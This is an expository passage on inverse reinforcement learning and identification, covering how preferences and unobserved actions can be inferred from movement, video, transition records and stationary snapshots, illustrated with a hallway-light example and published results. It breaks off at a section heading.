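Researchers who study movement use the same approach on a larger scale. They can film an arm, but the commands that the brain sends to the muscles are hard to record. In 2023 Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, presented a method for inferring what a person is trying to minimise from the movement alone. (*Inverse optimal control* is the engineers' name for inverse reinforcement learning, with costs in place of rewards.)

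The method assumes the person sees the world imperfectly, forms a belief about where things are, and acts on that belief. For each candidate set of costs, it computes how a nearly optimal person would behave, and then how probable the observed movement would be, averaged over everything the researcher can't see. It searches for the costs that make the movement most probable. The exact average is intractable, so the method treats the arm's behaviour as approximately linear near the observed path.

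For reaching, the cost function has three parts: the squared distance between hand and target at the end, the squared speed of the hand at the end, and the squared effort along the way. The first part has a fixed weight of one, and the method estimates the other two weights and the amount of noise in the person's movements and perception. With only four unknown numbers, the model has little freedom to assign each state its own value, as an unrestricted reward can.

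Straub and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of parameters, simulated 50 movements with each set, and tried to recover the parameters. They compared the results with those of an older method that requires the control signals as input, and gave that method estimates of those signals.

| Simulated task | Median error, new method | Median error, older method |
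|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 41% | 382% |

The older method also does not model imperfect perception, and in the reaching task it estimated the noise badly even when given the true control signals. The gap between the columns therefore overstates how much is lost when the controls are hidden.

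In a further test, a simulated person had to reach a target in a room where they could judge their position accurately only near a lamp. The person walked towards the lamp before heading for the target. An observer might think the person liked the light or needed it to see. Straub and colleagues had simulated someone with no liking for the light, and their method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, while the older method inferred a liking for that side of the room. But across 100 random settings, the two methods estimated the liking for light about equally well, though only the new one could estimate how poorly the person saw.

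These results show that recovery without control signals is possible when the researcher's model is right. All the movements, including the human reaching and walking, were simulated with the same equations used for the inference. The researcher has to supply the form of the transition law, the noise, the costs and the person's beliefs, leaving only a few parameters to estimate. Straub and colleagues say that a researcher who didn't know the dynamics at all would need a different kind of method, and that ambiguous solutions become a concern as the number of unknowns grows.

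Earlier work from the same group gives some idea of how much a wrong model distorts the estimates. In *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) simulated reaching movements whose noise grew with the strength of the command, as it does in people. When the inference left out this kind of noise, the error in the estimated costs rose from 0.027 to 1.766 on a logarithmic scale. Giving the simpler model the correct average amount of noise reduced the error only to 0.702. Schultheis and colleagues also applied their method to a rhesus monkey's real reaches. The fitted model produced movements that looked like the monkey's, but they couldn't check the estimated costs because nobody knows the monkey's true ones.

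Recordings of human movement have the same limitation. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) used motion-capture data from 15 people who each reached for a bar 20 times from each of five starting postures. The recordings contain the positions of the shoulder, elbow and wrist, but not the torques (turning forces) at the joints. They took the physics of the arm from a standard model, with masses from tables of body measurements, and estimated how much weight people give to seven quantities that they might be minimizing, including energy, torque and joint acceleration. Acceleration received the most weight, especially near the start and end of a reach.

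A single set of costs for all 15 people predicted their movements better than an earlier study's separate costs for each person. Mehrdad and colleagues report a 27% drop in average error, although the errors they list for the five postures imply about 20%. Better prediction is weak evidence that people dislike acceleration, because quite different costs can predict the same movement. The model also had a lot of freedom to fit the data, since its weights could change every two recorded instants.

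In these studies, the definition of an action also affects whether researchers can infer it from what they observe. In a two-joint arm with known masses, a given movement requires particular torques, so a researcher who defines actions as torques can calculate them from the film. If the actions were muscle contractions, the researcher couldn't calculate them this way, because someone can hold an arm still by relaxing it on a table or by tensing opposing muscles equally.

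### When the observer doesn't know the transition law

Without the electrician, the observer has to infer both the choices and the environment from the same record. Schur gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The set may be broken, or someone off camera may be using a remote control, and the video looks the same either way.

Schur proves that watching one person's behaviour, or an anonymous mixture of several people's, isn't enough in general to identify either the actions or their effects. The proof is a small counterexample in which a person chooses each of two actions half the time, and each of two possible next states occurs half the time. These frequencies are the same whether each action always leads to its own state or does so only three quarters of the time. The paper's main result is about when a record that identifies who was acting can do better.

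In this example the two explanations even imply the same frequency for each action, but they imply different preferences. Let the first state be a dark hallway and the first action be switching. A resident who switches half the time is indifferent, so b(m1−m0) = c. In the first explanation switching gives full control, so m1−m0 is 1 and a dark hallway is worth the effort of switching. In the second, m1−m0 is 0.5 and a dark hallway is worth twice that effort.

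In other cases the explanations also differ about the choices. Suppose one resident has full control over the hallway light and flips the switch on 60% of mornings. Another flips it on 70% of mornings, but in that house flipping the switch gives a dark hallway 75% of the time and leaving it alone gives one 25% of the time. Both hallways are dark on 60% of mornings, so the two residents produce the same record. Koopmans's prankster could swap one account for the other by blending the effects of the two actions and adjusting the choice probabilities to match.

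The earlier table for the hallway assumed a switch that always works. Without that assumption, the explanations for 60% dark mornings differ much more:

| Explanation | Resident tries to switch (q) | Dark if they try (m1) | Dark if they don't (m0) | What it implies about wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timer does everything | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Nothing about darkness, since trying has no effect |
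| The resident always tries and succeeds 60% of the time | 1 | 0.6 | Never observed | Trying is worth far more than its effort |
| The resident has full control | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Switching has a net value of +0.41 |

The top row prevents any conclusion about q. If trying makes no difference, the record is consistent with any habits the resident might have, so the data don't exclude any value of q between 0 and 1. By Lewbel's definition, q isn't even partially identified.

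Observing a world with more states doesn't by itself make hidden choices easier to infer. With 100 states and five actions, the record supplies 99 independent numbers for each starting state. An observer who knows the transition law has only four unknowns to determine from them, the independent choice probabilities. Without the transition law, there are 499 unknowns, because the effects of each action add another 99.

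### Why many actions can produce one visible change

Video adds another step between the choice and the record. In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) describe how an action, together with influences that nobody in the scene controls, changes the physical world, and how that change then alters the picture. At either step, different causes can have the same effect, just as 1 and −1 have the same square.

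Suppose the picture from the hallway camera goes dark. The light may have gone off, or someone may have hung a coat over the lens. A better camera could show which happened, but an observer who knows that the light went off still can't tell whether the resident or the timer switched it off. More complex scenes add more possible causes, since a moving camera, passing strangers and shifting backgrounds all change the picture. Nam and colleagues conclude that, without further information, there is no principled way to decide which of the visible changes the action caused.

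They therefore use some labelled actions as well as video. Their system first learns a vocabulary of small visible changes, such as an edge shifting or a part rotating, and combines them into a summary of each transition. It then uses 32 simulated sequences with labelled actions to connect the summaries to what the simulated body did. An older system's summaries were slightly easier to predict from the current picture, but much harder to translate into actions. A learner can therefore become good at predicting its own summaries without getting better at identifying the actions they represent.

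Stronger assumptions about the environment can remove much of the ambiguity. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) assumes that the present picture and the action completely determine the next picture, and that different actions always lead to different pictures. The effect of each action must also change smoothly as the picture changes. The pictures in which people take a given action must form one connected region, and the regions for any two actions must overlap. Lachapelle proves that a suitably trained system then assigns one code to each action and uses the same code everywhere. If the regions were not connected, a code could mean "left" in one part of the world and "right" in another.

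In the hallway, ruling out chance would rule out the unreliable timer, so the 60% would have to come from the resident's choices. The observer would know that on 60% of mornings the resident takes the action that darkens the hallway, but not whether that action is pressing the switch or leaving it alone, because the codes don't name the actions. If pressing the switch darkens the hallway, the value of darkness minus the effort of pressing is 0.41. If the timer always turns the light off and pressing the switch overrides it, the value of darkness plus the effort of pressing is 0.41.

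The proof also depends on people varying what they do. Lachapelle points out that if someone always takes the same action in the same situation, a system can predict every next picture without representing actions. For example, if a resident turns the light off every morning, the record is the same as if the light turned off automatically.

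## Can differences between people or periods separate choice from environment?

Suppose the hallway is dark on 60% of mornings in spring and 45% in autumn, and nobody has touched the wiring. The switch and the timer work as they did before, so the drop must come from the resident. Subtracting the autumn mixture equation from the spring one gives

0.15 = (q_spring − q_autumn)(m1 − m0)

The observer learns that the resident's habits changed, but not by how much. If the resident has full control of the light, they now press on 15 fewer mornings in every hundred. If pressing only raises the chance of a dark hallway from 0.25 to 0.75, they now press on 30 fewer mornings in every hundred.

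This reasoning depends on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some observed factor changes what people choose but not the effects of their actions. Here the factor is the season. It can also be a person's identity. If several people use the same television and it changes channel more often with some of them than with others, the difference must come from the viewers.

An observer needs a further assumption to split the product into its two parts. Economists have made one about random influences on the outcome, and machine learning researchers have made one about how widely people's habits differ.

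### One person in two periods

*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices* (Hu and Xin, 2019) uses the fact that people behave differently as an end date approaches. An executive close to retirement has less reason to work hard, but hard work presumably raises the firm's revenue as much as before. If so, changes in how revenue moves from year to year reflect changes in effort.

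Their main method needs a state that can take any value on a scale, so it can't use a light that is only on or off. Suppose instead that the observer reads the flat's electricity meter every evening and records how much less electricity the resident used than a fixed reference amount. Turning off the hallway light increases this saving, and so does anything else that reduces power use.

The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is *additive noise*, which means that the saving equals an average that depends on the action and the present state, plus a random amount that averages zero and has the same distribution whichever action the resident takes. For example, the fridge and the kettle may change the reading, but the distribution of those changes must be the same whether or not the resident turns off the light. The second is a stable transition law, which means that each action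 has the same average effect from the same starting state in both periods, and the noise has the same distribution.

Take only days that follow the same reading, so that the present state is fixed. Let m1 and m0 now stand for the average saving with and without switching, and let p be the probability of switching in a given period. The observer calculates three summaries of the readings for each period. They are the mean, the variance and the third central moment, which is the average cubed distance from the mean and measures how lopsided the readings are. Under the two assumptions,

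mean = p·m1 + (1−p)·m0

variance = p(1−p)(m1−m0)² + variance of the noise

third moment = p(1−p)(1−2p)(m1−m0)³ + third moment of the noise

The observer doesn't know the two noise terms, but each is the same in both periods, so they cancel when one period is subtracted from the other.

Suppose the mean saving is 8 units in the first period and 5 in the second. The variance is 9 lower in the first period, and the third moment is 96 lower. Write S for the sum m1 + m0 and R for the product m1·m0. The difference in variances works out as

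−9 = (8 − 5)S − (8² − 5²) = 3S − 39

so S is 10. The part of the third moment that comes from choices is (mean·S − R − mean²)(S − 2·mean). With S = 10 this is −6(16 − R) in the first period and zero in the second, which gives

−96 = −96 + 6R

so R is 0. Two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 0 must be 0 and 10. If switching is the action worth 10 units, the resident switched on 80% of days in the first period and 50% in the second, since those are the shares that produce means of 8 and 5.

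The algebra doesn't show which action is which. A resident who takes the action worth 10 units on 80% of days can also be described as avoiding the action worth nothing on 80% of days, so the same readings fit both descriptions. Hu and Xin tell the actions apart by assuming that one of them, such as working hard, tends to produce higher outcomes.

The third moment is essential because average effects of 1 and 9, with switching on 87.5% and 50% of days, would produce the same means and the same difference in variances. The difference in third moments, however, would be −42 instead of −96. Adding more periods would not replace the third moment, because each further comparison of means and variances only gives the sum of the two effects again.

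Third moments are hard to measure. If the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 5 units, a hundred days in each period would leave a standard error of about 92 on a difference of 96. Ten thousand days in each would reduce it to about 9. The method also fails if habits don't change, because the means are equal and the formulas divide by zero. An observer can see this in the data.

### From choice probabilities to wants

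Once the observer knows the choice probabilities and the transition law, they are in the same position as someone who watched the switch all along. Each state still has its free number, and the observer can remove it only by assuming something about preferences.

Hu and Xin assume that a person's utility in each period is ωs − ρy, where s is the state, y is 1 if the person makes an effort and 0 otherwise, ω is how much they value a higher state, and ρ is how much they dislike effort. Because this form has only two parameters per person, it rules out potential shaping. They also assume that passing tastes have the distribution that produces softmax choice, and the analyst has to supply the discount factor.

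The end date then helps separate the cost of effort from the value people place on later states. In the last period, effort has no later benefit in the model, so its net value is just −ρ. Someone who makes an effort half the time in that period must find it costless. In earlier periods, effort also raises later states, and the extra effort people make then shows how much they value those states.

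In practice, Hu and Xin estimate ω, ρ, the two effect curves and the noise distribution together. For each candidate combination, they compute how the person would behave in every period and how probable the observed states would be. They keep the combination that makes those states most probable.

Hu and Xin tested this on simulated people with ω = 0.8 and ρ = 0.3 who each made choices over ten periods. In the simplest design, the estimates of ω averaged 0.85 with 100 people, 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.87 with 10,000. The estimates of ρ averaged 0.35, 0.35 and 0.33. These are fairly close to the true values, considering that the method uses no data on actions, but the average estimate of ω is too high at every sample size and didn't improve with a hundred times as many people. Hu and Xin prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the curves become more flexible as the sample grows.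 Their simulations kept the flexibility fixed, which may explain the remaining error.

### Governors at the end of their terms

Hu and Xin applied the method to 142 US governors who served between 1950 and 2000 and could not run again because of term limits. The state variable is the logarithm of spending per resident, in constant dollars, measured in the year before the term and in each of its four years. The hidden choice is whether the governor makes an effort or shirks.

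Hu and Xin first reported that governors were 31% more likely to shirk in the last year than in the first (the probabilities they list give 30%). Less than three weeks later, in a version dated 1 July 2019, they put the increase at 42%, using the same governors and spending figures.

| Version | Shirking in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2019 | 60% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
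| 1 July 2019 | 54% | 59% | 67% | 77% |

Shirking rises in both versions, but the estimate of how much governors value spending changed from 16.1 to 24.8, and its standard error fell from 7.3 to 0.5. A standard error of 0.5 would normally suggest that re-estimating from the same data would barely change the result. The abstract of Hu and Xin's September 2020 version cites only simulations in support of the method and doesn't mention governors.

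The upward direction comes largely from the model. Anyone who values later spending and dislikes effort will shirk most when there is no later spending to influence, and the model includes no other reason for behaviour to change during a term. If governors care about what they leave behind, effort in the last year has a benefit that the model omits, and the estimated cost of effort is too low.

The estimates illustrate how a preference can be inferred from a hidden choice. In the June version, second-term governors have a 55% probability of shirking in their last year. Under softmax choice, that implies an effort cost of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 units of choice noise. Governors whose states allow only one term have a 97% probability of shirking, which implies a cost of about 3.7. Hu and Xin suggest that voters re-elect the more competent governors, who find effort easier.

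Comparing governors who can serve a second term with those who can't is less reliable than comparing years. Eligibility depends on state rules, so the two groups largely worked in different states. If effort had less influence on spending in the states with a one-term limit, some of the difference in estimated costs could come from the states' budgets rather than the governors.

The word "effort" may also be misleading. Hu and Xin use it to mean whichever unobserved action leads to higher spending, so a governor who worked late every night to cut the budget would be counted as making little effort.

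### When the state is only on or off

For the hallway light, comparing two periods isn't enough. The observer has only two measurements, the shares of dark mornings in spring and in autumn, but four unknowns (two habits and two effects). Hu and Xin explain that when a state has only a few possible values, a choice changes the whole shape of the state's distribution, so the observer can't use additive noise to separate habits from effects.

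Their solution is to find a second outcome affected by the same choice. Suppose the resident has a master switch that controls both the hallway light and a porch light, and each light sometimes fails independently of the other. Among mornings with the same starting state, only the resident's choice affects both lights, so any correlation between them must come from that choice. By comparing this correlation across different starting states, the observer can work out the resident's habits and the switch's effect on each light. The method requires the lights to respond independently once the resident has chosen, because the observer would mistake a power cut that darkened both for a choice.

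With only one on-off state, the observer can still add the assumption that the person maximises utility of a known form. Hu and Xin say that this identifies the unknowns *locally*, meaning that no other solution lies close to the true one, though one may lie further away. In their simulations of this case, the estimated effort cost averaged 0.33 when the true cost was 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a single estimate could easily be near zero or twice the true value.

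People may also differ in lasting ways that the observer can't see, such as competence. Hu and Xin show that the observer can account for these differences if the data cover at least five periods. The governors' records have five yearly figures, but the study adjusts only for observed differences, such as party.

### Many people in one environment

Schur uses differences between people, while Hu and Xin use differences between periods. An observer knows which of several people, called demonstrators, is acting at each moment but never sees their actions. The demonstrators may behave differently, but they all face the same transition law, so a demonstrator's identity affects the next state only through their actions. Schur compares identity to an instrumental variable, which in economics is a factor that affects an outcome only by changing one of its causes. Here, though, the cause is the action,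 which is hidden.

In any one state, each demonstrator's distribution of next states is then a mixture of the same action effects, weighted by that demonstrator's own choice probabilities. The observer has to infer both the effects and the probabilities from these distributions.

Three hypothetical residents have identical hallways, which are dark on 30%, 50% and 90% of mornings. If pressing always turns the light off and an untouched light goes off on 10% of mornings, the residents press on 22%, 44% and 89% of mornings. If pressing works 90% of the time and an untouched light goes off 30% of the time, they press on 0%, 33% and 100%. Many other pairs of effects also fit these outcomes.

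Among the explanations that fit the record exactly, Schur's *minimum-volume* criterion selects the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out. With two actions, that is the one with the smallest difference between pressing and not pressing, here 90% and 30%. With three actions, the effects are the corners of a triangle, each demonstrator is a point inside it, and the criterion selects the smallest triangle that contains every point. Schur calls this principle conservative because it attributes no more influence to actions than is needed to explain the differences between people.

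The smallest triangle is the true one only if the points are spread widely enough, so Schur's theorem requires the demonstrators' policies to be *sufficiently scattered*. It also requires the effects of the actions to be linearly independent, and the number of demonstrators and the number of possible next states to each be at least the number of actions. Under these conditions, the minimum-volume solution recovers both the effects and every demonstrator's policy, up to a relabelling of the actions. The observer must know the number of actions beforehand.

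Sufficient scattering is a demanding condition. For every state and action, at least one demonstrator must never take that action in that state. With only two actions, one resident must always press and another must never press. Otherwise the residents' records don't cover the full range, and the minimum-volume solution makes the switch look weaker than it is.

This is a problem for inferring preferences, because a softmax chooser takes every available action at least occasionally, so a group of softmax choosers can't satisfy the condition exactly. Suppose the true figures for the three residents are 22%, 44% and 89%. The criterion gives 0%, 33% and 100%. The middle resident's estimated net value of switching is then −0.69 instead of −0.22, which is a tolerable error. The estimates for the other two are infinite, since under softmax choice only an infinitely strong preference would make someone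 never press or always press. Real people may follow strict rules in some situations, which makes the condition easier to meet, but it has to hold in every state where the observer wants an answer.

Hu and Xin don't need such extremes. In the meter example they recover habits of 80% and 50%, because the shape of the noise provides the information that Schur gets from extreme demonstrators. But Schur places no restriction on the noise, so an action may change both the average next state and how unpredictable it is.

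If two actions have the same effect, such as pressing the switch with the left hand or the right, Schur can recover only their combined frequency. Because each state is solved separately, "action 1" might mean pressing in one state and waiting in another. Schur proves that a single labelling applies to every state if the states form one connected space, the effects change continuously across it, and no two actions ever have the same effect. The observer can then learn what each label means from a few examples of known actions. If the space has several disconnected parts, the observer needs examples from each part.

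The paper also proposes a way for neural networks to approximate the solution from limited data, but reports no experiments. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would recover only people's policies, not their preferences. And because it relies on people behaving differently, the observer can't simply treat them as one person with one set of preferences.

### What models recover from video

Machine learning researchers use *latent action models* to infer a stand-in for the missing action from video. One network turns two successive frames into a code, and a second network is trained to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Researchers hope that a small enough code will describe the action, because the action is the most useful thing to know when predicting the later frame.

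Lachapelle points out that if the code's size were unlimited, the first network could use the whole later picture as the code. Prediction would then be perfect, but the code would reveal nothing about the action. Lachapelle's theorem therefore allows only a limited number of codes.

When the theorem applies and each code stands for one action everywhere, a learner needs only enough labelled examples to match codes to actions.

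The theorem assumes that the current picture and the action determine the next picture. Ordinary video breaks this assumption because backgrounds and cameras move too. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this does in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. One set of recordings had a still background, while in the other, videos played behind the body as the camera shook and the body's colour changed.

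The researchers knew the true actions, so they could check how well a linear formula recovered them from the codes. They then trained an imitator on the codes and gave it a small number of labelled runs so it could translate the codes into real movements. They scored it against an imitator that had every action label, with a score of 1 meaning equal performance.

When the background moved, a widely used method called LAPO did worse than imitating the few labelled runs and ignoring the rest of the video. LAPO's codes could describe the background instead of the body and still predict the next picture well.

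Several changes to the method made the true actions eight times easier to recover from the codes. Comparing pictures up to ten steps apart doubled the quality by itself. Expanding the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 improved it by another factor of two and a half, because a code that large can represent nearly everything that changes, including the action. The imitator then has to learn a lot of irrelevant detail, and it still did only slightly better than one trained on the labelled runs alone.

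Using labels earlier made the largest difference. Nikulin and colleagues used the labelled runs they had been saving for the translation step, about 2.5% of the data, while the codes were forming. Performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to a score of 0.44. Every method in the comparison had the same labels, so the gain came from when the model used them. Shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with early labels, compared with 63% without them.

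This is still less than half of what full labels achieve, and the gain didn't carry over well to new bodies. When the model learned from three of the bodies and then controlled the fourth, it did no better than an imitator trained only on the fourth body's labelled runs.

Nikulin and colleagues' experiments also complicate Lachapelle's explanation of why a fixed list of codes works well in practice. Forcing codes into such a list made the codes worse even when the background was still. One possible reason is that the simulated bodies move with continuously varying forces, while Lachapelle's theorem assumes a short list of separate actions.

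*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) and *Segment to Focus* (2026) continued research on the problem. *Segment to Focus* tries to learn codes that capture only the part of each change that the actor controls, without using action labels during that learning. It still uses a small labelled set at the end to translate the codes into actions.

Knowing who is acting might also help. If everyone appears in front of the same mix of backgrounds, the backgrounds can't explain why the pictures change differently for different people. Schur mentions work by Levine and colleagues that compares recordings of several agents to find the parts of a scene they control. But people who post videos usually film in their own surroundings, so the background changes along with the person.

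### When time or identity changes the environment too

Suppose the resident turns off the light on half of the days in both periods. Between the periods, the fridge breaks, and its replacement uses three more units of electricity a day. The mean saving falls from 8 to 5, while the variance and the third moment stay the same. Hu and Xin's formulas then give average effects of 8 and 5 and choice probabilities of 1 and 0. An analyst would report that the resident took one action every day in the first period and the other every day in the second, which would fit both sets of readings perfectly.

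A third period can expose the mistake. If the resident later cuts down to 20% of days, comparing the second and third periods gives the correct effects, 0 and 10. These contradict the effects from the first comparison, so the analyst knows something is wrong, but not which comparison to trust. Hu and Xin note that an analyst with recorded choices could directly test whether the transition law is stable. Without recorded choices, consistency across several periods is about the best check, and it is useless if the person's habits never change.

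The governors' terms began in many different years, so a national trend in spending wouldn't by itself look like a change in effort between year one and year four, but anything else that affects spending and varies with the year of the term would. For example, a new governor may inherit a predecessor's budget, in which case first-year effort has little effect on first-year spending. Skill can also change with experience. If an executive's hour of work achieves more after ten years than after one, a method that assumes a stable transition law will attribute some of that improvement to effort.

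Differences between people are riskier still, because people's circumstances usually differ along with their habits. Suppose, for example, that two neighbours each press the switch half the time and find pressing it a nuisance worth one unit. The first neighbour's switch always works, the second's works half the time, and neither has a timer. The first neighbour's hallway is dark on 50% of mornings and the second's on 25%.

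As in the earlier example of a switch that gives only half control, the first neighbour must value a dark hallway at one unit and the second at two. An observer who assumes both switches are perfect concludes that the second neighbour presses on 25% of mornings and slightly dislikes a dark hallway, valuing it at about −0.1, even though this neighbour wants darkness more than the first does.

Preferences can also shape the environment. The residents who most want a dark hallway may buy more reliable timers, which keep their hallways dark more often. An observer who attributed the extra darkness to residents pressing the switch more often would be right that they want darkness but wrong about how they get it, and would mispredict what happens if a timer breaks. Moving residents between flats by lottery would help, because the observer could then see several residents with the same wiring and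 timer.

A change that affects only a person's reasons for acting is better for separating choice from environment than a change of person or the passage of time. Hu and Xin need such a change for people whose situation has no end date, because those people have no reason to behave differently from one period to the next. For a firm, they suggest the capacity of its rivals, which affects how much the firm invests but not how that investment changes the firm's own capacity. For the resident, it could be the price of electricity. A higher price gives the resident more reason to turn off the light but doesn't change how the switch works, so an observer who watches the light can use the price. An observer who reads the meter can't, because the resident may also boil the kettle less, which lowers the reading too.

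## What can be read from snapshots of where people ended up?

An observer now looks into ten thousand hallways every morning, different ones each day, and always finds half of them dark. There are no timers, and pressing a switch always flips the light. The residents may hardly ever press their switches, so that each light has a 1% chance of changing from one day to the next, or nearly all of them may press every day, which makes the chance 99%. At either of these rates, or any rate in between, as many lights go off each day as come on, so the observer would find half the hallways dark every morning.

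Watching one hallway for a week would usually show whether the rate was 1% or 99%, but we can't do that with unlinked snapshots. Biologists have the same problem with cells. *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* explains that measuring a single cell destroys it, so researchers have to infer how cells change over time by measuring different cells, each only once.

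### More unknowns than equations

A distribution is *stationary* if it reproduces itself from one day to the next. If μ(s) is the share of hallways in state s, this means that

μ(next) = Σ μ(s) · P(next | s)

where the sum runs over the present states. For the hallways it reduces to

(share dark) × (chance that a dark one lights up) = (share lit) × (chance that a lit one goes dark)

The observer knows what share of hallways are dark and what share are lit, but not how likely each kind is to change. If half the hallways are dark, the two chances must be equal, but they can have any size above zero. If 60% are dark, a lit hallway must be one and a half times as likely to change as a dark one, but the observer still can't tell how large either chance is.

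The gap between unknowns and equations grows with the number of states. With 100 states, there are 9,900 independent transition probabilities, but a stationary snapshot gives only 99 equations. An observer who knows the transition law needs to find only how often residents choose each action in each state, but with five actions that still means 400 unknowns.

Repeating the snapshot doesn't help while the shares hold steady, but it does after a disturbance. If a fault turned on every light in town one night, 1% of hallways would be dark the next morning in a town of rare pressers, and 99% in a town of daily pressers. A snapshot from one more morning would give a second equation, enough to work out both chances, provided the fault hadn't changed anyone's habits.

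### How a distribution can still yield a reward

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless recovers a reward from a distribution over states. The method starts with a guess at the reward and trains a simulated softmax chooser to pursue it. It then compares how much time the chooser and the real people spend in each state, adjusts the reward, and repeats until the two distributions match. Researchers call this *state-marginal matching*.

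The adjustment comes from a formula for how the mismatch changes with the reward:

slope = (1/σT) · cov( Σ h(μ*(s)/μ(s)), Σ ∇r(s) )

Here μ* is the people's distribution, μ is the simulated chooser's, T is the length of a path, and ∇r(s) is the gradient of the reward of state s with respect to the reward's parameters. Both sums are along a path, and the covariance is over all simulated paths. The function h depends on how the researcher measures mismatch, but it is always a decreasing function. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward along paths through states where the people spend more time than the chooser does.

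The method can produce an answer because Ni and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on states, that people are softmax choosers, and that the learner can run simulations in the people's environment. The hallway example shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. Suppose 60% of hallways are dark, with β = 0.9 and σ = 1 as before, and the residents care only about the light. They then have equally strong reasons to leave a dark hallway alone and to press the switch in a lit one, since both result in darkness, so they do both with the same probability, p. The shares stay constant if 0.6(1−p) = 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6. The logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.41, and dividing by 0.9 makes a dark step worth 0.45 more than a lit one.

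The same assumption resolves the puzzle of the 1% and 99% pressers. If half the hallways are dark, p must be 0.5 and the residents must be indifferent. Someone who nearly always leaves the light alone, whether it is on or off, can't be acting on a preference that concerns only the light.

In general, a reward on 100 states contains 99 numbers that matter, since adding the same constant to every state's reward changes nothing. A snapshot also provides 99 numbers, so it may determine the reward uniquely, but the matching counts don't guarantee this.

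One more unknown upsets the balance. Let the residents also like or dislike pressing, by the same amount in both states. All three rows below produce hallways that are dark 60% of the time:

| Feeling about pressing | Presses when dark | Presses when lit | Extra value of a dark step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it by 4.6 units | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.03 |
| Doesn't mind it | 40% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Enjoys it by 4.6 units | 67% | 99.98% | 7.8 |

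The largest value is nearly 300 times the smallest, but the residents prefer the dark in every row. If they feel the same about pressing in both states, that feeling can't by itself move the share away from one half. The snapshot therefore shows which state they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

Ni and colleagues prove that their learned reward equals the true one up to a constant when the world's states are linked in the sense described earlier. But the proof assumes that the learned reward produces the same optimal behaviour as the true one, which a matching distribution doesn't ensure. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, point out that it is easy to construct two different policies with identical distributions over states. For example, people who walk round a block clockwise spend as much time on each side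 as people who walk round it the other way.

The shares are also not a direct measure of preferences. In one experiment, Ni and colleagues specified a uniform distribution over a square room for a chooser that always starts in one corner. The learned reward rose with distance from that corner, because the chooser needs a larger reward to visit places that take longer to reach.

Ni and colleagues learned rewards for simulated walking and running bodies from a single expert demonstration. New agents trained from scratch on those rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's score. In these tests they also mixed the expert's whole paths into the calculation, so the method had linked sequences and not just a distribution. They then used a reward learned from a four-legged body to train one with two disabled legs. It scored 141, less than half the 316 from training on the true reward. A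 copied policy scored −30, so the learned reward was useful in the new body, while the copied behaviour wasn't.

### When people respond to the crowd

Drivers avoid busy roads, so the value of a route depends on where everyone else is driving. *Mean-field games* describe large populations in which each person responds to the distribution of the whole crowd. In equilibrium, everyone's best responses together produce that same distribution.

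*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) look for policies that explain such an equilibrium. Both take the stationary distribution and the transition law as known and require any candidate policy to keep the distribution steady, but a great many policies do this, as in the hallways.

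To narrow the choice further, the method requires a candidate policy to reproduce the average values of certain features of people's states and actions, which the learner also knows. Among the policies that do, it picks the one with the most randomness in its actions, a rule called *maximum causal entropy*. In the half-dark town, this rule alone would select residents who press half the time. If the learner also knew that residents press on 1% of days on average, the method would select residents who press 1% of the time, so only information about actions separates the two results.

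Both papers estimate these averages from recorded paths of states and actions, not from snapshots. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a policy that matches people's averages earns the same reward as their behaviour. Alkır and colleagues report that their recovered policies closely matched the originals in simulations of malware spreading and of consumers making choices, but different rewards can still explain the same behaviour.

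### The evidence in an unbroken vase

A single glance into a hallway is weak evidence of the resident's preference. If a timer would have turned the light off half the time anyway, a resident who always turns it off is only twice as likely to leave the hallway dark as one who never touches the switch. Earlier presses of the switch leave even less evidence, because later ones overwrite them.

Some states preserve more of their history. The vase in Alice's room, for example, stays broken once someone breaks it, so an intact vase is evidence about every step since she arrived. If an indifferent person has a 5% chance of breaking it at each step and a careful person never breaks it, the indifferent person's vase is still intact after 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Finding it intact favours a careful person by 1 to 0.36, or about 2.8 to 1. After 100 steps, the probability is 0.6% and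 the ratio is about 169 to 1.

The observer multiplies their starting odds by these odds. After 100 steps, someone who initially believed that one person in a hundred was careful would put the probability that Alice is careful at 63%.

If nobody passes near the vase, it stays intact whether people are careful or indifferent, so the odds between the two stay at 1 to 1 however long it survives. Its survival is also weak evidence of how much Alice cares. An owner with a 0.1% chance of breaking the vase at each step would still have it after 100 steps 90% of the time, so its survival favours a perfectly careful owner over this owner by only 1.1 to 1.

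### Summing over every possible past

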